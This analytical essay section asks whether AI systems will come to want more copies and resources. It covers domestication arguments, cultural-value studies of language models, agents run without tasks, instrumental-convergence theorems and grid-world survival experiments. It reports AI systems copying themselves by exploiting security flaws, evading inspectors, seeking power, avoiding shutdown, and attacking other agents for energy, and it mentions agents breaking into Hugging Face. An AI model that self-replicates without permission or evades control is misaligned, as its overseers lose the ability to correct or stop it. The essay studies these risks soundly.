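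Müller and colleagues object that thousands of users and companies can copy and modify published models, so conditions are more like the wild than a farm. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes. If owners want different things, it could be harder for one selfish type to take over. But some owners will deliberately breed for harmful traits, such as skill at hacking, and Boudry accepts that this could do real damage. He attributes that damage to human intentions rather than blind evolution, though this distinction doesn't reduce the harm to victims.

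A better objection is that AI developers select for intelligence, which may make a system better at getting around its owner, whereas breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it harder to fence in. Boudry points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. That is good evidence that ability alone doesn't create a wish to escape, but chess programs lack abilities that could help a system escape, such as writing software, persuading people or renting servers.

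Müller and colleagues add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers judge complex systems mainly by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model does something disastrous once in ten million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, yet a billion tasks a day would produce about 100 disasters. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and knew nothing about genes. But a dangerous dog could bite only the people near it, whereas every copy of a popular model shares its hidden fault.

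Domestication is therefore a strong reply to the claim that markets must produce selfish AI, but a weaker reply to the worry that they sometimes will. It also fails if agents reproduce without permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. Defenders can search for such copies, which still need computers to run on. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He thinks obedient AI will help the defenders, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

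### A single owner

Selection between lineages requires competition. If one company, government or group of cooperating owners controlled all copying, it could hold the number of copies of the fastest-growing type constant, or stop running that type. Hendrycks acknowledges that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent natural selection in this way. But the owner would have to want to do this, and an owner who rewarded agents only for profit might select for the same traits as a competitive market.

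Imperfect control also selects for copies that evade it. Suppose an owner's inspectors delete all but one of a million unauthorized copies, missing the last because it differs in a way they can't detect. If the survivor doubles every month and its copies inherit the difference, there are about a million again after 20 months, all undetectable. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, and want human control of AI reproduction to be complete. An owner who can cut the power to every machine doesn't need to tell the copies apart, but doing so would do serious harm once hospitals, banks and power stations depend on the same machines.

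## Why AI trained on human data might inherit a taste for comfort

Selection can favour AI systems that are eager to copy themselves only if some exist. If nearly all AI systems took on the aims of people in rich countries, who mostly have small families and want pleasant lives, few of these systems might want more copies of themselves. The argument from affluence could then still hold even if copies cost little to make.

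A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it by people in rich societies where people have few children. The developer then tunes it to give answers that human raters score highly and that fit the company's guidelines. Many raters live in poorer countries, but companies in richer ones write the rules they follow. This training might produce a mind that prefers a varied and agreeable life to a growing number of descendants.

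Training data is more mixed than this suggests. People in societies with low birth rates also write business plans and novels about galactic empires, and models learn from books written when families of eight were common. Some of the data doesn't come directly from people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, lists both text from the internet and material generated by other models.

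The argument also merges three claims: that a model can describe the values of affluent societies, that it expresses them by default, and that it acts on them when free to choose. One of these can be true without the others. A historian can describe a Viking's outlook without sharing it, and someone who praises exercise may rarely do any. Only the claim about action bears directly on how many copies there will be.

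### Answers to value surveys

Much of the research on the values reflected in models' answers uses a map the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed to compare countries. The map draws on ten survey questions, such as how happy people are, whether they trust others, how important God is in their lives and whether abortion is ever justifiable. A statistical method condenses each country's average answers into positions on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to wellbeing, tolerance and a say in public life. Societies tend to move towards self-expression as they grow richer and safer.

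Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) published the first widely cited study to place models on this map, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions and told each to answer as an average human being. All five leaned towards self-expression. Of 107 countries and territories, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 units away on the map), Andorra and the Netherlands, which all have fertility well below replacement. It was furthest from Jordan (4.10 units), Libya and Ghana, which all have fertility above replacement.

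A place near Finland on the map is still weak evidence of a preference for few copies. None of the ten questions asks how many children people want, and countries in very different parts of the map have low fertility. Moldova and Tunisia were among the three countries furthest from GPT-4's answers, yet both have below-replacement fertility. Self-expression also isn't the same as comfort, since one sign of it is willingness to sign petitions.

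Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how reliable such placements are. They used 12 models, including AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, and several models from China. They asked each question under 30 instructions, each pairing one of ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half when the tone was neutral.

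Their exact positions are much less certain. A change of tone alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, which is about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' data. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. Nguyen and Ahmad measured the problem with a ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ<sub>seed</sub> + σ<sub>prompt</sub>) / σ<sub>culture</sub>

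Here σ<sub>seed</sub> is how much a model's answer varies when researchers repeat a prompt, σ<sub>prompt</sub> is how much it varies with the wording, and σ<sub>culture</sub> is how much the models differ from one another. In 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent) the ratio was above 1, meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models.

This casts more doubt on comparisons between models than on the tendency they share. If every model's average answer to some question lies between 8.7 and 9.3 on a ten-point scale, and rewording the question moves each average by half a point, nobody can say which model is highest, but all of them are still close to 9.

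Nguyen and Ahmad also doubt that the training data explain the lean, because three Chinese Qwen models show it too. This test is limited because they asked every question in English, and Qwen models also learn from a lot of English text. Using other measures, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Western models put autonomy first while Chinese models favoured harmony. This difference may not matter much for the number of copies, because China's fertility is even lower than Finland's.

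### Dilemmas and national portraits

Direct questions can also fail to reveal a model's leanings, because developers train many models to avoid taking sides. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) therefore turned the ten questions into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. The question about the importance of religion, for example, became dilemmas such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with days off that staff can choose. The model must support or oppose the change, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to each answer.

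The researchers tested three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. All three leaned further towards secular and self-expression values when given dilemmas than when asked directly. Under direct questioning, 40 per cent of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. Ordinary surveys may therefore understate the lean, at least in small models. To check the dilemmas, 65 people in Vietnam answered both kinds of question, and their survey answers predicted their choices for six of the ten topics.

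Dang and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to push their answers along one axis of the map. The answers also moved along the other axis, by 72 to 81 per cent as much on average. Values seem to be linked inside models, as they are among people. If so, a tolerant and secular model might also want few descendants, but the dilemmas did not test for this. The model also loses nothing in these dilemmas, whichever option it picks.

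The evidence that models can describe values is much stronger. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash how people in 40 countries would answer the survey. They used a different scale, on which the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. On average, the models' estimates were 0.15 to 0.24 units from the latest survey results. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units away.

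The models were worse at describing change. Their descriptions of a country best matched surveys taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. In ten countries whose values had shifted steadily in one direction, the models typically showed only 45 to 68 per cent of the shift. A model that learned a society's aims from text might therefore learn slightly dated ones, and keep them after the society's aims had changed.

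One sentence of instructions can change the values a model expresses. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, its distance from the real Jordanian answers fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The average distance across all countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, but the same kind of instruction increased the model's distance from the Finnish answers from 0.20 to 2.43. The lean towards self-expression is a default that whoever writes an agent's instructions can often override. An owner could probably make an agent talk like an expansionist without retraining the model.

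### Eighteen runs without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six models as agents, running each three times. The instructions told every agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Each agent could store notes in a database and message a human operator. After each response, the system started the agent again with its earlier messages and thoughts, for ten cycles in all.

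The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, including all six with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents gave themselves projects. One o3 agent read up on ant colonies, then designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its own notes, so it revised the experiment. In the other seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

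In 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is limited evidence that AI trained on human text has no urge to expand. The lack of requests is better evidence than the lack of copying, because the agents had no way to copy themselves but could have asked the operator for more computing power. But even if 15 per cent of all such runs would include a request, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 18.

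The runs are also poor evidence of a taste for comfort. No agent could rest for long, because the system restarted it after every response. Each agent's instructions described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so it is unsurprising that all 18 explored something. Ten cycles are too few to show whether an agent would eventually decide it had done enough.

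A smaller experiment suggests where such projects come from. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let an agent based on the small model Qwen3-4B set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, which the model must have seen many times in training. The agent explored its computer only when the instructions encouraged it to, and it sometimes repeated a task because it hadn't recorded finishing it. Larger models choose more interesting projects, but they may also draw them from their training data.

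### Models in conversation with themselves

Another way to remove the task is to connect two copies of a model and let them talk. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the company's report, quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence in 90 to 100 per cent of conversations. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the 30th turn most were writing about cosmic unity or collective consciousness. Some conversations ended in emoji or a meditative "silence". Nautilus also reports that Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to drift into, and had not trained the model to produce it.

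A civilization of minds like these might well stay at home. But in April 2026, Anthropic published a larger comparison of its models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each, and newer models behaved quite differently.

| Model | Most common subject | Typical ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss in 32% of conversations |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | The conversation as a performance (46%) | Single emoji back and forth (57%) |
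| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

The bliss state had disappeared by the 4.5 generation, which came out in late 2025. None of the models showed much sense of direction without an outside goal. Some pairs first invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, does not list a test of this kind.

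*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a simple explanation for the earlier result. Anthropic trained Claude to be kind, curious and open-minded, which gave it a slight tendency to talk like a hippie. When a model replies to itself, slight tendencies build up. If each reply contained 10 per cent more spiritual language than the last, the amount would grow 17-fold over 30 replies. On this account, the conversation could end in bliss even if the model had no preference for bliss or anything else.

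### Comfort or a habit of text

A model can describe a state as joyful without having steered the conversation towards it. An agent that sought comfort would give something up to get it, or would stop working once it had enough. Neither Szeider's experiment nor the free conversations offered such a choice.

Some of Anthropic's other tests are more relevant, and their results mostly suggest that models don't favor comfort. In one test, models choose between being more helpful and receiving measures meant to improve their own welfare. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 chose the welfare measures less often than most earlier models did. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, had the strongest preference for difficult, creative and beneficial tasks of any model tested up to then, according to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One would expect these preferences in a product whose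 developer trains it to be useful. Mythos 5.1 often remarked that it might describe its situation positively only because of its training.

Language models' habit of continuing text in ways that fit their training explains most of what they do without a task. Given an empty prompt, they write programming exercises, philosophy or small talk, depending on the model. When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", it wrote serial stories, often about animals, that ran for 50 to 100 turns. One-word replies would have taken less effort, if the idea of effort applies to a model.

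The same models routinely start extra copies when they have a task to do. In long programming jobs, Mythos Preview launched subagents, further instances that each take on part of the work, so that several lines of research could run at once. It did not do this out of any desire for descendants, and a preference for a quiet life did not stop it.

There is decent evidence that models express the values of affluent societies by default, but almost none that they act on a wish for comfort. The experiments are too short and restricted to rule one out. The disappearance of the bliss state also shows how much these tendencies can change from one release to the next, so they are a poor guide to what AI will want in a century.

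### The price of one more

Even if AI inherited human preferences about family size and acted on them, it might still make many copies. How many children people have depends on what having a child requires as well as on what they want. Having a child takes a pregnancy, years of care and often a large part of a parent's income, none of which is needed to copy an AI.

Affluence can make children more expensive, because a parent who stops work for a year loses more when pay is high. Families can therefore shrink as a country gets richer even if people like children just as much. In a 2023 Gallup poll, Americans said that the ideal family had 2.7 children on average, while the country's fertility rate was about 1.6. People may not want that many children themselves, but the gap suggests that cost is one reason families are smaller. Singapore's incentives to have children have not reversed its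 fertility decline, which suggests that cost is not the only cause. But the incentives cover only part of the cost, and subsidies cannot reduce the time a pregnancy takes.

Economists describe the effect of price with a demand curve. A simple one is

N = N<sub>0</sub> × (p<sub>0</sub>/p)<sup>ε</sup>

Here *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number someone wants at today's price *p*<sub>0</sub>, *N* is the number they want at a new price *p*, and the elasticity ε measures how strongly the number responds to price. Only the price changes, while preferences stay the same.

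Suppose that a child costs $500,000, including parents' time and lost income, and that a typical parent has 1.5 children at that price. A mind with the same preferences can make a copy for $500, a thousandth as much. If the elasticity ε is 0.5, it will want 47 copies. If ε is 1, it will want 1,500, which would cost $750,000, the same as the parent spends on 1.5 children. Even an ε of 0.05 would raise the number from 1.5 to 2.1, which is replacement level for humans.

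The weakness of this calculation is that it stretches a curve far beyond any price that parents have ever faced. People may simply want three children and no more. A curve that levels off at three is

N = 3 / (1 + p/$500,000)

The table compares it with the first curve, with ε at 0.5.

| Price of one more | First curve | Curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $250,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
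| $50,000 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| $5,000 | 15 | 3.0 |
| $500 | 47 | 3.0 |

The two curves give the same family size at today's price and nearly the same size at half that price, so we could hardly tell from surveys of parents which curve is right. But at $500, one predicts about 16 times as many copies as the other. Human fertility is therefore a very poor guide to how many copies a mind with human preferences would make.

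Even an AI that wants only three copies of itself may produce a large population. If each copy has the same preferences and makes three of its own, the population quadruples every round, and ten rounds turn one mind into about a million. A human generation takes around 30 years, but a round of copying could take days. The population stays small only if the copies regard three as enough for the whole lineage.

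Cheaper hardware might not remove all of a mind's reasons to avoid copying itself. It might worry about what would happen to its copies, or dislike sharing its savings, friends and job with them. If avoiding these problems were worth $5,000 per copy to the mind, the full price, including that $5,000, would fall only about 90-fold, to $5,500, and the first curve would give 14 copies instead of 47. A mind that objected to copying on principle would make no copies, however low the price.

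A copy might also be a poor substitute for a child. Many parents want to raise somebody new with a partner and watch them grow up. An adult duplicate who remembers the same childhood offers none of that, so someone could strongly want children but have no interest in copies, while someone who never wanted children might welcome a copy to share the work.

If a copy earns more than it costs, as the contract lawyer's first copies did, a mind would have to turn down money to keep its numbers small. Some would, just as some people turn down overtime, but even a few that kept copying themselves would soon outnumber the rest. Companies decide how many instances of present agents to run, even though the agents might write that they prefer a quiet life.

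## Why AI might come to want more resources and more copies

An AI system that places no value on descendants might still copy itself because the copies help it achieve another goal. Similarly, a haulier who doesn't value lorries for their own sake buys a second one when the first can't carry all the orders. The thesis of instrumental convergence generalizes this to say that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. If the thesis is right, surveys of what models value could find that they value comfort and still poorly predict how many copies they would make.

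### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2007) argued that systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) predicted that such a robot would resist being turned off, steal resources, and break into other machines to copy itself.

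Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its present name. He preferred not to call these tendencies "drives", because the word suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill in a tax return, yet people with very different aims have a reason to do it. With the qualifications that both writers add, the argument about resources runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses the actions that it expects to advance the goal most.
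2. For most goals, more energy, matter, time and computing power make success likelier or more complete.
3. Getting more of them costs the goal less than it gains.
4. Nothing else that the agent wants rules it out.
5. So the agent tries to get more resources.

Two further premises lead from resources to copies:

6. Hardware that runs a copy does more for the goal than the same hardware would in any other use.
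7. The copy works for the same goal.
8. So the agent spends some of its resources on copies.

Premise 6 depends on the kind of work the AI does. In slides from Self-Aware Systems' *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a chess robot's goal is to maximize the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. Copying helps this robot greatly, because a thousand copies can play a thousand opponents at once. A robot whose goal is to win one world championship match would do better to use the same hardware to analyze each move more deeply.

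An agent can also protect its goal by spreading copies of itself over many places, because damage usually happens in one place, as Omohundro (2013) pointed out in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He still expected each copy to guard its own existence, since it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Bostrom thought software that could copy itself exactly might care little whether any particular copy survived, as long as something with the same goal did.

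### A worker with the same goal

Premise 7 explains why a copy is more attractive than other help. An exact copy starts with the same goal as the original, whereas an employee has their own life and aims, and a newly designed AI system might turn out to have an unexpected goal.

Let *q* be the chance that a copy keeps working for the goal, *g* what a loyal copy adds, *d* the damage a disloyal one does and *u* what the same hardware would add in its best other use. Making a copy then helps the goal if

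q g − (1 − q) d > u

Suppose a loyal copy adds 10 units of value for an agent, a disloyal copy subtracts 90, and using the hardware for something else would add 4. The agent should copy itself only if it is more than 94 per cent sure that the copy will be loyal. If a disloyal copy would merely be useless, the threshold falls to 40 per cent.

Even a perfect copy of an agent can compete with the original if their goal refers to the agent itself. Copies that want chess games won, no matter which of them wins, can share the work, but they are rivals if each wants to be world champion. Omohundro writes that the benefit of replication depends on exactly how the goal is formulated. Copies can also become less alike as they learn different things, which matters more for a probe on a thousand-year voyage than for a helper that runs for ten minutes.

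Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rational agents don't have to keep their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. If they are right, a copy that drops the original's goal is not being irrational. But the original still has the goal when it decides whether to make a copy, so it still has a reason to make copies that will keep that goal.

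Bostrom also considers a mind that cares only about its home planet. He argues that it would still have a reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it. Once it can build self-copying probes, one successful launch is enough for the whole expansion. He adds that impatience would not necessarily stop it, because an agent that gives less weight to the distant future discounts the rewards of a later launch and the resources used for that launch by the same factor.

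The desire for safety is a serious difficulty for the idea that comfortable civilizations stay at home, because a comfortable mind may still want more resources to protect itself. Bostrom limits this argument to agents that have the technology to expand with little effort and no rivals of similar power. The argument also depends on whether the probes a mind sends out stay loyal. A mind that wants safety has to weigh the defences its probes might build against the risk that their distant descendants come back as enemies.

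### A theorem about optimal agents

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, whereas *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved theorems about what optimal agents tend to do. The paper uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. The agent's actions determine the chances of reaching each next state, and every state carries a reward.

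Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to an off switch, after which nothing ever changes. The right path leads to a hall with three rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them. It wants the highest average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters.

Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the off switch and the three rooms in 24 ways. The off switch gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, a room gets it, so the robot should go right. With 999 rooms, going right is best in 99.9 per cent of the arrangements.

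Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It applies when the outcomes on one side contain a copy of the outcomes on the other, as the three rooms contain a match for the single off switch. For any set of rewards, at least as many of its rearrangements then favour the larger side as favour the smaller. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions. It follows that in many environments, avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score.

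One definition of power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by how well an agent would do on average if its goal were picked at random. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot at the off switch can expect a reward of 0.5. A robot that can choose between two rooms can expect 0.67, and one that can choose among three can expect 0.75.

The proof covers only optimal agents, which always find the best possible plan. It assumes a finite world that the agent can observe fully, and enough symmetry for outcomes on the two sides to match. The results about shutdown also assume that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. No current AI system is optimal, and real environments rarely meet these assumptions, though Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over.

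"Most" here means most of the possible rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random. A developer who wants the robot to accept shutdown can try to put the reward of 10 on the off switch. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but say it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The theorem also doesn't show that agents accumulate resources, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture, and it doesn't cover copies. Extending it to copies requires an assumption about whether copying preserves the agent's options. An agent that can delete its copies at will can still do everything it could do before, and more. But if the copies use up the only fuel or refuse to be deleted, making them closes some options and opens others, and the theorem no longer gives a clear result.

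### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow (2024) makes the most detailed case against the thesis. Gallow first points out a gap in the usual argument, which is that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail.

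Gallow then asks what an ideally rational agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. The model gives every complete way the world could go a random score for how much the agent likes it. The scores are independent and have the same average. For any two actions, the agent is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second, so it is as likely to prefer seizing a power station as leaving it alone if those are its only options.

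When the agent has more options or makes a series of decisions, it still tends to favour actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires in many situations, and to choose paths that offer more choices later.

The last of these biases is partly in line with the work of Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can either work alone, which leads to one outcome, or copy itself and then choose among nine others. If its desires are random, there is a nine in ten chance that the outcome it likes best requires copying. But if the agent can't control what the copy does, copying leaves more to chance, so the first bias works against copying.

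Having more choices also doesn't necessarily mean having more safety or resources. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The agent is more likely to play, because most of its possible plans begin with playing.

The robot at the fork in Turner and colleagues' model cares only about the states it visits. The agent in Gallow's model can also care about how it reaches them. For example, it might object on principle to copying itself, even if copying led to everything else it wanted.

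This objection is strong against the claim that almost any goal leads to expansion, but weaker against the claim that the goals people actually give AI systems do. An agent with random desires would be no more likely to prefer 1,001 cured patients to 1,000 than the reverse. But companies ask for more sales, fewer errors and faster proofs, and extra resources usually help with such goals. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, agrees that training an AI system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, and concludes that judging the danger requires empirical work on what AI systems will want.

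Other critics question how much this reasoning shows. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support its conclusions about danger. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that an agent might want only a limited amount of power. States seek power without trying to destroy every other state, partly because they may place some value on the lives of people elsewhere. An AI system could similarly want ten more copies but not a billion.

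### Errands with an end

Many tasks are finite. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building a better computer or hoarding money would delay the milk, so a rational agent would do neither. Most work that people give to AI agents is more like this errand than like maximizing something forever.

Bostrom replies with the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. It could use extra resources to recount them, and keep acquiring more for further checks as long as nothing else served its goal better.

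The reply works only if checking uses up nothing the agent cares about. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of success and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, the second by 0.009 and the third by 0.0009. If the agent counts each check as a loss worth one-millionth of the whole job, it stops after three. If it counts checks as no loss at all, it never has a reason to stop.

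Designers can do a lot to limit an agent's demand for resources by penalising it slightly for the time and computing it uses, or by telling it to stop once success is likely enough. The second method is less secure, because an agent that only needs a 99.9 per cent chance of success may choose any plan that achieves this, including a wasteful one.

An AI agent with a finite task can still have a reason to make copies of itself. If it has an hour to find a rare book, it might start 50 copies to ask 50 shops. The task limits how many copies are worth starting and how long they are worth running.

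Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from a Utrecht University project, objects to the chess robot example. It argues that a chess program searches only among chess moves, so it can't discover that stealing computers would help. Dangerous strategies appear only if someone builds a program that can look beyond the game. It would be unsurprising, for example, if an armed drone that had learned chess shot its opponent. The post describes the chess programs of 2018 fairly, but present agents have general tools and can often start more instances. The objection is now more useful as advice to restrict what agents can do, since an agent without permission to start processes can't easily copy itself, whatever its goal.

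### Agents on a grid

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests what language models do when they can gather resources and reproduce. It adapts Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents live off sugar scattered over a grid, by having a language model choose each agent's actions.

The world was a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Agents could see a 5-by-5 area around them, exchange messages with others nearby and remember notes from their last three steps. The energy rules were simple:

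| Action or event | Change in energy |
|---|---|
| Move one square | −2 |
| Stay put | −1 |
| Send a message | −1 |
| Reach an energy source | +50 |
| Reproduce | −150 |

An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents needed the energy from three sources to produce one offspring. In some experiments, agents could also give energy away or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

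The study used eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a smaller "mini" version of each), two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4) and two from Google (the Flash and Pro versions of Gemini 2.5). To study reproduction, Masumori and Ikegami switched off sharing and attacks and let the population grow without limit. They ran this test only with GPT-4o-mini because running a growing number of agents became too expensive.

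Nobody had instructed the agents to reproduce, but their population grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few died. Most reproduced soon after they reached 150 energy, while a minority saved up much more first.

In another experiment, which ran for 1,000 steps with a limit of 60 agents, most of the energy lay in two patches. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in the patches once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit. GPT-4o agents kept exploring even though they had enough energy.

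Like the second model, GPT-4.1-mini tried to reproduce often and shared little. Its agents stopped moving when the rules prevented further growth and moving used twice as many resources as staying, so their staying put does not show that the model preferred comfort to expansion. An AI can be content to stay where it is and still make as many copies as the rules allow.

Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and both Gemini models in 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

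In a last test, the agents had 20 steps to fetch treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time despite the poison. For those three models, the assigned task outweighed survival, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general instinct to survive.

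### What the grid can't show

In Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, each agent had to choose one of six actions at every step: move in one of four directions, stay or reproduce. An agent choosing at random would have an 84 per cent chance of reproducing within ten steps if it had enough energy throughout. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but they report no such comparison for reproduction. Without one, exponential growth is weak evidence of a wish to reproduce. In Szeider's 18 runs without a task, the instructions offered agents no way to expand, and no agent asked for one.

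The number of trials was small. The percentages in the two-agent test are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and setting. GPT-4o's 83.3 per cent would then mean it attacked in five of six trials.

GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent when one added sentence told agents that they were players in a simulation game. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with and without the sentence.

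Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since they became rarer when the model took the setting for a game. The result fits at least as well with a model that continues whatever kind of story it seems to be in. Rewording the option to kill made little difference to the attacks in their preliminary tests. They attribute the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival that models learn to reproduce. Models could do this without having any lasting goal of survival.

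All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the reproduction test with models from 2026. The closest successor is *TerraLingua* (2026), a grid world where agents have limited lifespans and can use a fixed amount of energy to create a new agent. The offspring inherits its parent's personality traits with small random changes, so the design could show selection as well as individual choice. The rules again include reproduction among the agents' options.

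*You Only Align Once* (2026) studies cooperation in a world closer to the original Sugarscape. A hundred agents on a 20-by-20 grid need both sugar and spice. Half of them burn sugar quickly and the other half burn spice quickly, so they have to trade to survive, but they can also cheat their trading partners. Researchers could use such a world to test whether agents hoard, but this study is about trade and trust.

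### Recent conduct and developers' rules

AI agents' behavior outside toy worlds is more informative, though harder to interpret. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, attributed the behavior of OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mainly to an interest in how the evaluation scored them. An agent with that kind of interest can seek access and computing power without wanting descendants.

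AI companies have written rules against expansion for its own sake. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in a constitution published in January 2026, not to gain or keep power in ways that people have not authorized. OpenAI told its models, in the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, not to treat self-preservation or the accumulation of computing power and other resources as goals in themselves. It reorganized the document in October 2026.

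Rules like these show what developers want, but models may not follow them. Even if models always did, the number of copies could still grow, because owners could start as many as they wanted.

### Three sources of expansion

Suppose a company has 10,000 hours of recordings to transcribe and 50 copies of an agent end up running. The company may have ordered all 50. It may have started one agent, which launched 49 more to finish sooner. Or the agent may have wanted more copies of itself and used the job as an opportunity to make them. The copies use the same amount of electricity in each case, but the way to reduce their number differs. In the first case, the company would change its orders. In the second, it would change the task or the agent's permissions. In the third, what the model wants would have to change.

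Researchers could tell these cases apart by changing one circumstance at a time.

| Change | If copies are the agent's own goal | If copies are a means to the task | If the owner ordered the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra copies stop helping with the task | Copying continues | Copying stops | Copying continues until the order changes |
| The task ends | Copying continues | Copying stops, apart from needless checks | Depends on the order |
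| The owner withdraws the order to copy but doesn't forbid copying | Copying continues | Copying continues while it helps | Copying stops |
| The agent gets an unrelated task | The wish for copies stays the same | The number of copies changes with the task | The number follows the new order |

Computer logs can settle many cases without an experiment, because they record which account started each process and what instructions it had. They are less useful when an agent starts helpers on its own authority, because a wanted helper and an unwanted descendant both appear in the logs as a new process.

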